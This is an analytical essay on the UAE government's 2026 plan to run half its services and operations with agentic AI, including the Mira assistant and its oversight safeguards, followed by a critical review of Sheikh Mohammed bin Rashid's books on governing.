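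Sheikh Mohammed shares control of the plan with Abu Dhabi. He calls it the government's largest transformation project and issued it under the directives of President Mohamed bin Zayed, whose brother Sheikh Mansour, the second Vice President, oversees it, at least on paper. Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that carries it out. Sheikh Mohammed chairs the Cabinet, which approves each stage, but Sheikh Mansour chaired the Ministerial Council for AI and Development when it reviewed the project's phases and targets in July, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

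In May the Cabinet decided how each federal body would take part, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Every ministry and federal entity forms a team under its own minister or head, which sets targets and chooses the indicators used to assess the change. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert, covering services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It approved a programme to train 80,000 employees, from ministers to new recruits. Al Gergawi puts the entire federal workforce at 80,000. The training counts towards promotions, appointments and appraisals, so staff are under pressure as well as ministers.

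The government set the 50 per cent target before working out how to reach it. In a progress review that month, Al Gergawi told Sheikh Mohammed that his team had begun by identifying the "requirements and mechanisms" needed, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. On 20 May, Al Gergawi presented five tracks to more than 400 senior officials at a retreat in Abu Dhabi.

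| Track | Led by | Target or task |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future | 80,000 trained staff with the output of 800,000 |
| Technology and data | Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for AI | Approved systems, adoption procedures and secure infrastructure |
| Internal operations | Maryam Al Hammadi, Secretary General of the Cabinet | 50 per cent of operations, with teams for personnel, finance, procurement and audit |
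| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Complex decisions ten times faster, with a 100 per cent gain in accuracy and quality |
| Public services | Mohammed bin Tuleiah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs | 50 per cent of services |

The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November calls for cutting the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50 per cent, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. That would make them at least twice as fast, a more modest target than the tenfold gain for complex decisions that Al Gergawi had announced in May. The two targets cover slightly different work, so the new one may not be a retreat.

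The strategy also sets a target of improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. Work that is already 80 per cent accurate cannot become 90 per cent more accurate, so the target makes sense only if it means removing nine in ten errors. Checking that would require a count of the government's current errors, which the announcement does not give.

### From four agents to Mira

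Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the government's first four agents, which were launched at the May retreat. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the customer service agent finds information for staff who answer the public, and the technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians. The tax audit agent verifies data and speeds up reviews. As described, the agents mostly help employees, which falls far short of the "autonomous execution and decision-making" that Sheikh Mohammed had announced a month earlier. The tax agent deserves the most scrutiny because an audit error can cost a company money.

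Al Gergawi said his own ministry already ran about 140 AI assistants. In June the government gave 50 federal entities 90 days to develop their own AI agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*.

On 2 September the Cabinet approved an AI adviser for itself. According to Al Amir, in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies, legislation and strategies, estimate their effects, look up practice in other countries and make recommendations. They also follow up on ministers' decisions. Ministers still decide, but a Cabinet that wants faster decisions will be tempted to accept the system's recommendations. At the same meeting Sheikh Mohammed said that the country, which Iran had bombarded that year, would not wait for ideal circumstances.

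Sheikh Mohammed opens each government season by meeting his team and setting a direction. He has told them that he wants the UAE's government to be the best in the world, as Al Amir reported in *Sheikh Mohammed: 'I want UAE government to be the best in the world'* (2026). This goal resembles that of Vision 2021 but has no target date.

In November the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run their AI agents. These bodies reach the AI systems through a single secure gateway and can reuse each other's tools, so each ministry should not need to buy its own. The strategy requires at least 90 per cent of the government's agentic AI to run on secure government infrastructure, though private firms supply much of the technology. Two days after the Cabinet's approval, Sheikh Hamdan, the Crown Prince of Dubai, announced the first 17 partners, a mix of national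 and international companies, according to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*.

The public will experience the changes through Mira, a personal assistant due in March 2027, eleven months into the two-year plan. According to Al Bayan's report of the Cabinet meeting (2026), Sheikh Mohammed described Mira as a single point of access to all federal services, on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. He ordered every federal body to connect its services to Mira by deadlines the Cabinet sets.

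Bin Tuleiah, who leads the services track, explained in August how such an assistant should work. At present, people have to find the right service, work out which body is responsible, collect the documents and follow up on the application. With an assistant, they would only have to say what they want. The assistant would work out the steps, explain them and ask for consent. It would then use information the government already holds, carry out the steps in the government's systems and report the result. He said the government would judge an assistant by whether it completes the service, not by how many messages it exchanges with the user.

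### What counts as half

The April, May and November announcements do not define the 50 per cent. Neither does the UAE Government's public explainer, *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), which gives 2028 as the deadline. If a definition exists, it is probably in the project's operating rules, which the national committee issued in August with an introductory guide. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad (2026) describes these as a single framework for governing the project and standardising how government bodies carry it out.

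The wording of the target has also become looser. In April the target was for half of government to use "autonomous" models that make decisions. By June Al Gergawi was speaking of models "supported" by agentic AI, according to Emarat Al Youm (2026), and the November strategy uses the same word. The later wording would cover an official who reads an AI summary before deciding a case, even though the AI system makes no decision.

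Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the plan's 50 per cent target was achievable if it meant "AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", especially simple ones that many people use. He said that trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

The meaning of "half" also depends on what the government counts. Federal bodies offer 1,633 digital services, so converting 817 of them would reach half. But a few services, such as visas, may account for most transactions, so a ministry could convert many minor services without most people noticing a change. Counting transactions would avoid this problem but leave out internal work such as audits. "Sectors", a word that appears in several announcements, would be the least precise unit to count.

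The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have reportedly raised their own target to 75 per cent. The claim comes from *An Emirates ID for AI Agents*, a sponsored column by a technology executive in Middle East AI News, so it needs confirmation. If it is true, the two bodies furthest ahead are headed by Al Gergawi, who runs the project, and Sheikh Mansour, who oversees it.

### Human review, errors and appeals

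Official statements about human control have changed in tone since April, when Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that could run a series of actions "without human intervention". In August, Al Hashimi's slogan for the strategy track was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The same month, The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, reported that officials would remain responsible for setting priorities and making important judgments.

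The most detailed safeguards are in a design guide for public services that the national committee issued in August. Al Bayan (2026) reports that agents must protect the user's privacy and get consent before taking any action. When a case is unusual or a system fails, the agent should pass the case and everything done so far to a specialist member of staff, so that the user doesn't have to start again. Users must also be able to ask questions, correct mistakes and object to the result.

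These are good rules, but the guide sets standards for service designers, and Al Bayan's account does not mention who would rule on an objection, how quickly, or whether a human must reconsider the decision. Consent is also a weak protection when someone needs a residence permit and Mira is the main way to get one.

In October Al Olama described an "agents' control tower" for tracking the decisions of AI systems, according to Sky News Arabia. This monitoring could catch errors users miss, such as a wrong entry in a shared record that several agents then rely on.

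Outside experts mostly want the government to sort decisions by how much is at stake, which the announcements do not do. An analyst at the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that governments should establish which decisions AI can make alone, which need human review and which must be led by people. He also called for continuous auditing, because bias is a particular risk in a population with so many languages and cultures. Another expert, quoted by Aletihad (2026), would keep a person involved in any transaction that concerns payments, legal rights or sensitive personal data.

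Health care may get firmer rules than other services. In May the Cabinet approved drafting a federal law on AI in health, which would cover safety standards, patients' rights and legal liability, including who pays when an AI system makes a mistake. The announcements include no equivalent for tax, visas or business licences, although AI agents may be introduced in those services first.

There is no public record yet of harm from the plan. *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the plan as a possible future risk. The entry is AI-generated, does not represent the OECD's official view, and dates from April, before the first agents started work.

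### Results, and who measures them

The government's main evidence of success is how much people use its services. In the year to September 2026, federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions, and customer satisfaction with priority services reached 92 per cent, according to figures that the Cabinet reviewed and Al Amir reported. Government apps had 15.8 million downloads, and federal bodies carried out 471 digital projects.

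The transaction count shows that the systems work at scale. It is weaker evidence that people like them, since only the government can renew a visa. The satisfaction figure is a more direct measure, but it covers only priority services, and the government both chose those services and published the score.

International rankings support part of the official case. The United Nations' 2024 E-Government Survey ranked the UAE 11th of 193 countries on an index that combines online services, telecommunications and education. The World Bank's governance indicators have for years placed the UAE in roughly the top fifth of countries for government effectiveness. But they place it in the bottom quarter for voice and accountability, which covers elections, free expression and the press.

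The government treats international rankings as targets, so even they are not entirely independent of the method. At the May retreat, Al Olama argued that governments that adopt agentic AI early would lead global governance and competitiveness indexes. A government that works to improve its ranking may well improve its services too, but it has most reason to improve the parts the index covers.

Ministers could also game the 50 per cent target by splitting one service into several, converting the easiest ones first, or relabelling an existing chatbot as an agent. Their teams set their own targets and indicators, and Sheikh Mohammed judges them partly on speed. The government can reply that the August rules standardise the work and that the Cabinet reviews it. Mira will be a better check, because from March 2027 anyone will be able to see whether it can complete a request. But the public still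 won't see internal operations such as procurement and audit.

Quick, honest services matter a great deal to people who would otherwise lose days to paperwork, and many elected governments provide worse ones. Still, efficient services do not make a government accountable. A user may be able to object to a permit decision made by Mira, an AI agent, but has no vote on whether AI agents should handle permits at all.

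The Federal National Council, the partly elected assembly, can make recommendations. In July, Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council considered several, including some on statistics and open data. Outsiders could check the 50 per cent figure if the government published its list of converted services, with the number of transactions, errors and successful objections for each.

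## The books and what they argue

For twenty years, Sheikh Mohammed has been writing about how to govern. His main books are *My Vision* (2006), *Flashes of Thought* (2013), *Reflections on Happiness and Positivity* (2017), the memoir *My Story* (2019) and *Lessons from Life* (2025), whose second part, *The Letters*, came out in September 2026. He has also published collections of poetry since 1990, according to the e-book service Everand.

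### Two editions of *My Vision*

*My Vision: Challenges in the Race for Excellence* appeared in Arabic on 23 April 2006, less than four months after Sheikh Mohammed became Ruler of Dubai. He gave the first copy that day to Sheikh Khalifa, then President of the UAE, according to Dubai Protocol's *UAE President Receives from Mohammed bin Rashid the First Version* (2006). The publishers, one in Dubai and one in Beirut, promised an English version "soon", according to Khaleej Times' *Shaikh Mohammed's new book focuses on Dubai's astounding development* (2006).

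The first English edition of *My Vision* probably appeared in 2012, about six years after the Arabic original. Hareb's *Winds of Business Change* (2014), a chapter in an academic collection, cites a 2012 edition. A library record for Al Maktoum's *My Vision* (2015) names the Dubai Government Media Office as publisher, and the bookseller Bookbot's page *My vision* also lists the English version under 2015. But a chapter printed in 2014 could not cite a book from 2015, and the ISBN in Books Arabia's *My Vision* comes shortly before the one that the same publisher gave *Flashes of Thought* in 2013. The Arabic text therefore came out before Dubai's debt crisis of 2009, but most English readers read the book after the crisis.

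### The argument of *My Vision*

The book's best-known passage is a parable. In Hareb's retelling, a gazelle wakes up every morning in Africa knowing that it must outrun the fastest lion or die, and a lion wakes up knowing that it must outrun the fastest gazelle or die. The moral is that both have to run. Applied to a city, this means that a lead is never safe, because competitors are also trying to get ahead. The retelling suits a ruler who wants to be first, since its lion must catch the fastest gazelle, although a real lion can live on the slowest.

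The parable probably comes from finance rather than Africa. In *Modern Fable*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, O'Toole (2011) traced it to an *Economist* survey of technology in the City of London, dated 6 July 1985, and suggested that Dan Montano of Montano Securities may have written the parable. Thomas Friedman called it an African proverb in his bestseller *The World Is Flat*, a year before *My Vision* came out. It is still used in Dubai. According to Tabrez (2026), Mohammad Al Gergawi, who runs the federal AI project, shared a video of Sheikh Mohammed's version in April 2026, the month the project began.

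Sheikh Mohammed thought that most of the Arab world was losing this race, and he blamed its rulers. The Arab nation, he wrote, "suffers from a crisis of leadership and management", a remark that Gulf News' *Shaikh Mohammad reveals in his first book* put in its headline. His remedy was a leader with a vision who can manage, build a team and take decisions in time. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him a passage, possibly from another book, that tests such a vision by asking who will benefit and how, whether specific plans link its phases, and whether it is realistic. These are good questions, but in Dubai the Ruler who sets them also judges the answers.

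The book calls for decisive, timely choices, but it also invites citizens, residents and companies to take part in "consensus planning", according to Khaleej Times. These aims can conflict because consensus takes time. When they did, Sheikh Mohammed could choose speed, as he had when he gave Dubai Internet City a 365-day deadline.

He is most direct about what government should do for business. In an extract from *My Vision*, he writes that a successful government may differ from a failed one only in "the number of obstacles it removes" from its citizens' path. Even a government that cannot build a race track, he argues, can at least clear the way. He complains that students, merchants, investors and women in the Arab world all face such obstacles, as does anyone trying to get through an airport or obtain a certificate. He asks whether officials serve citizens or the other way round.

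According to a biography summarised by The National (2024), Sheikh Mohammed visited government offices first thing in the morning to catch latecomers. Some got a final warning and others lost their jobs.

The extract makes the government's part sound smaller than it was. Dubai cut paperwork, but it also provided the land and owned many of the companies that built on it. Doanh Nhân Plus, a Vietnamese business magazine that drew five lessons from *My Vision*, put megaprojects first, and the Palm is a good example of how they worked. According to the 2024 biography, planners proposed a circular island, but Sheikh Mohammed rejected it and sketched a palm tree because the fronds would give houses and hotels more beachfront. This shape allowed more valuable plots on one island.

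Sheikh Mohammed also argues that other Arab and Muslim countries can repeat Dubai's success. This is hard to reconcile with the parable, in which somebody always loses, and with the book's last part, where Dubai is the leading city of a "Central World Economic Zone", a position that many cities cannot share. Few other governments could copy the method anyway, because few own most of the empty land and can change the law by decree.

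He compares Dubai to Cordoba, the capital of Muslim Spain, as a place where religions and cultures live together. Books Arabia's description goes further, claiming that people in any society that agrees to excel will coexist "without the slightest problem", with Dubai as the proof. People from all over the world live in Dubai in peace, but its foreign residents need permits to stay and have no vote, so its example does not show how well different groups would get on if they had to share power.

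### From running a government to its purpose

*Flashes of Thought* expands on answers Sheikh Mohammed gave in a question session at the Government Summit in February 2013, according to his introduction, quoted by OverDrive. It came out in Arabic that May and in English in September, according to Gulf Business. Its subjects include government performance, Cabinet reshuffles, women's empowerment and the Arab Spring. In the foreword, quoted by Emirates 24|7, Sheikh Khalifa recommends it to young officials as a chance to learn from "a seasoned successful Arab leader".

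*My Vision* had made the case for Dubai's model to the Arab world, and the new book was aimed more at the people who had to make that model work. It covers more than 30 subjects in 144 pages, and fewer than five pages on each leaves little room for evidence. Sheikh Mohammed himself writes that he is "no scientist" and does not claim to be a wise philosopher. He put one of his themes more sharply in a 2015 essay, listed on Project Syndicate's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum* page, where he warned that complacent governments meet the same fate as most companies.

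*Reflections on Happiness and Positivity* (2017) has a more developed argument, about the purpose of government. Sheikh Mohammed argues that a government should make people happy, as well as pass laws, protect rights and provide schools and hospitals. He thinks it should do this by creating conditions in which people can achieve their own ambitions, rather than by trying to control them.

He cites Aristotle, the historian Ibn Khaldun and the American Declaration of Independence, which he says guarantees everyone a right to happiness, though the text refers to a right to pursue it. A government that has to make its people happy has a far larger job than one that leaves them free to pursue happiness, and he never quite makes clear in the book which he means.

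Mohammed bin Rashid tries to make happiness a practical goal for government. He separates personal happiness, which has its own laws, from the happiness of a society, which the state can influence. Safety, housing, infrastructure, health care, education, opportunity and a balance between work and leisure contribute to a society's happiness, which he insists governments can measure. When a journalist asked how much he would spend on happiness programmes, he replied that the whole state budget served that purpose. He added that happiness saves money because happy people are healthier and more productive.

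Mohammed bin Rashid asks whether anyone could imagine hostility between governments and their peoples if governments truly aimed at happiness. Such hostility is easy to imagine, because people disagree about what would make them happy, and his list leaves out any say in who governs them.

The book also claims that by 2017 the UAE's government was the most competent in the world and its people among the happiest. The chapter cites no ranking for either claim. The World Bank's governance indicators support a high position for the government but not first place.

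### The memoir and the books for children

*My Story* appeared in Arabic in January 2019 and later in English. It has 50 chapters, one for each year of Sheikh Mohammed's public service. In one, he stands bewildered at Heathrow as a boy and dreams that Dubai might have its own airport, according to a British business website's *Book review*. In another, The National reported, his father turns down the chance to be the UAE's first President and insists on Sheikh Zayed. Nobody can check the Heathrow story because it is a private memory. The story about the presidency makes both ruling families look good, so it needs support from someone outside them.

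In 2021 Dubai's media office turned five episodes from his early life into a children's collection, *My Little World*. In one, he rescues a baby gazelle, according to Dubai Media Office's *GDMO launches a collection of Mohammed bin Rashid's stories for children*. The title of another book, *The Journey from the Desert to the Stars*, recalls a line in *Reflections*, where he names a flight to Mars as the country's next goal.

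### *Lessons from Life* and *The Letters*

*Lessons from Life* came out in Arabic on 14 September 2025 and in English that October. Mohammed bin Rashid said its 35 chapters put values and principles ahead of projects, according to SceneNow's *Sheikh Mohammed Releases New Book Marking 60 Years in Service*. *The Letters*, a collection of 26 letters, followed on 6 September 2026. In the first, addressed to President Mohamed bin Zayed, he writes that cities and buildings matter less than the spirit of the nation, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches 'The Letters'* (2026). This is a change of emphasis from *My Vision*, where he offered Dubai itself as proof that he was right.

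*The Letters* also covers education, media ethics and the future of AI (Ramoul, *The Letters*, 2026), but it keeps the older economic ideas. A letter to his son Sheikh Maktoum, the Minister of Finance, praises the "merchant mindset" behind Dubai's prosperity (Ata, *'You are one of the pillars of this nation'*).

His belief that Dubai and the UAE are an example to other Arabs has hardly changed either. He said *Reflections* was meant to give the region hope and restart Arab development, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid releases new book*. But he has become less critical of other governments. In 2006 he accused Arab leaders of failing, whereas in 2017, after citing a report that young Arabs were the most pessimistic in the world, he wrote that he did not want to blame anyone.

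He also treats obstacles as opportunities throughout the books. In *Reflections* he recalls asking friends in the desert what they saw. Most saw only sand, while he saw a pillar of the national economy. He credits that outlook with helping to bring in more than 14 million tourists a year.

### The books as evidence

*My Vision* was published three and a half years before Dubai's debt crisis, which centred on Dubai World, a company that did not exist when the book came out. The book therefore could not explain what happens to Dubai's model when property prices fall, or who repays a state-linked company's loans.

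None of the 24 chapter titles in *Reflections* refers to the 2009 crisis, in which Dubai needed a rescue before recovering. The chapter on facing obstacles would have been a natural place to return to it, but the debts Mohammed bin Rashid discusses there are old federal ones, which he says his government paid off. The launch of *Lessons from Life* included only a general reference to "crises and joys". He could have used the 2009 crisis to illustrate his teaching that every difficulty is an opportunity.

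*My Story* is more reliable on dates than on what events achieved. It gives the correct date for the union agreement of February 1968, which his official biography gets wrong. But the Library of Congress study contradicts the memoir's account of the unification of the armed forces in 1976. Sheikh Mohammed may well be describing accurately how he felt that day, but his account dates a single army some twenty years too early.

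The books are least reliable when Sheikh Mohammed judges himself. The headline of a 2025 Khaleej Times article, *'Never wronged anyone'*, came from his reflections in *Lessons from Life*. In 2021 an English court had found that agents acting with his authority hacked phones, which he denied.

### Reception

Most published reactions to the books are admiring, and many come from institutions with a reason to admire them. In 2008 *My Vision* won the Sheikh Khalifa Emirati Book Prize, named after the President to whom Sheikh Mohammed had dedicated the book (Dubai Protocol, *Hamdan bin Mohammed receives the Sheikh Khalifa Emirati Book Prize*, 2008). Mohamed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, thanked him for *My Story*, calling him "my teacher, my brother" (Harper's Bazaar Arabia, *Sheikh Mohammed's new book My Story*). When *The Letters* went on sale in October 2026, Al Bayan published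 an essay presenting him as an exception among leaders who write.

The Arabic edition of *Lessons from Life* outsold *My Story* in its first ten days, according to Dhanjal in Khaleej Times. That suggests real demand, but sales to readers would be easier to judge if the publisher reported bulk orders by government offices and companies separately.

Foreign reviewers have also been warm, but less uniformly. The reviewer in *Book Review Flashes of Thought* first heard about Dubai from two colleagues at Harvard and thought it sounded like a fairy tale. Spear's, a British wealth magazine, found *Flashes of Thought* full of the "grand statements" typical of autobiographies and self-help. Academic use can be just as uncritical. Hareb treats the lion and the gazelle as a lesson in agility without asking whether a race is a good model for governing a country.

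There is a strong case that the books serve to present the state. A government office published an English edition of *My Vision*, and in 2017 the UAE's consulate in Erbil launched Kurdish translations of it and *Flashes of Thought*, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017). *Lessons from Life* is due in nine more languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Malayalam, according to Explorer's *Lessons from Life*. Many of Dubai's foreign workers speak those three languages, so the translations would also reach people Mohammed bin Rashid already governs.

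The books are official promotion, but their arguments can still be right, and *My Vision* complains about obstacles more bluntly than most official prose. The books are good evidence of what Sheikh Mohammed wants officials, investors and other Arabs to believe about his government. They are much weaker evidence of how well it works, because he chooses the examples and leaves out the most expensive failure.
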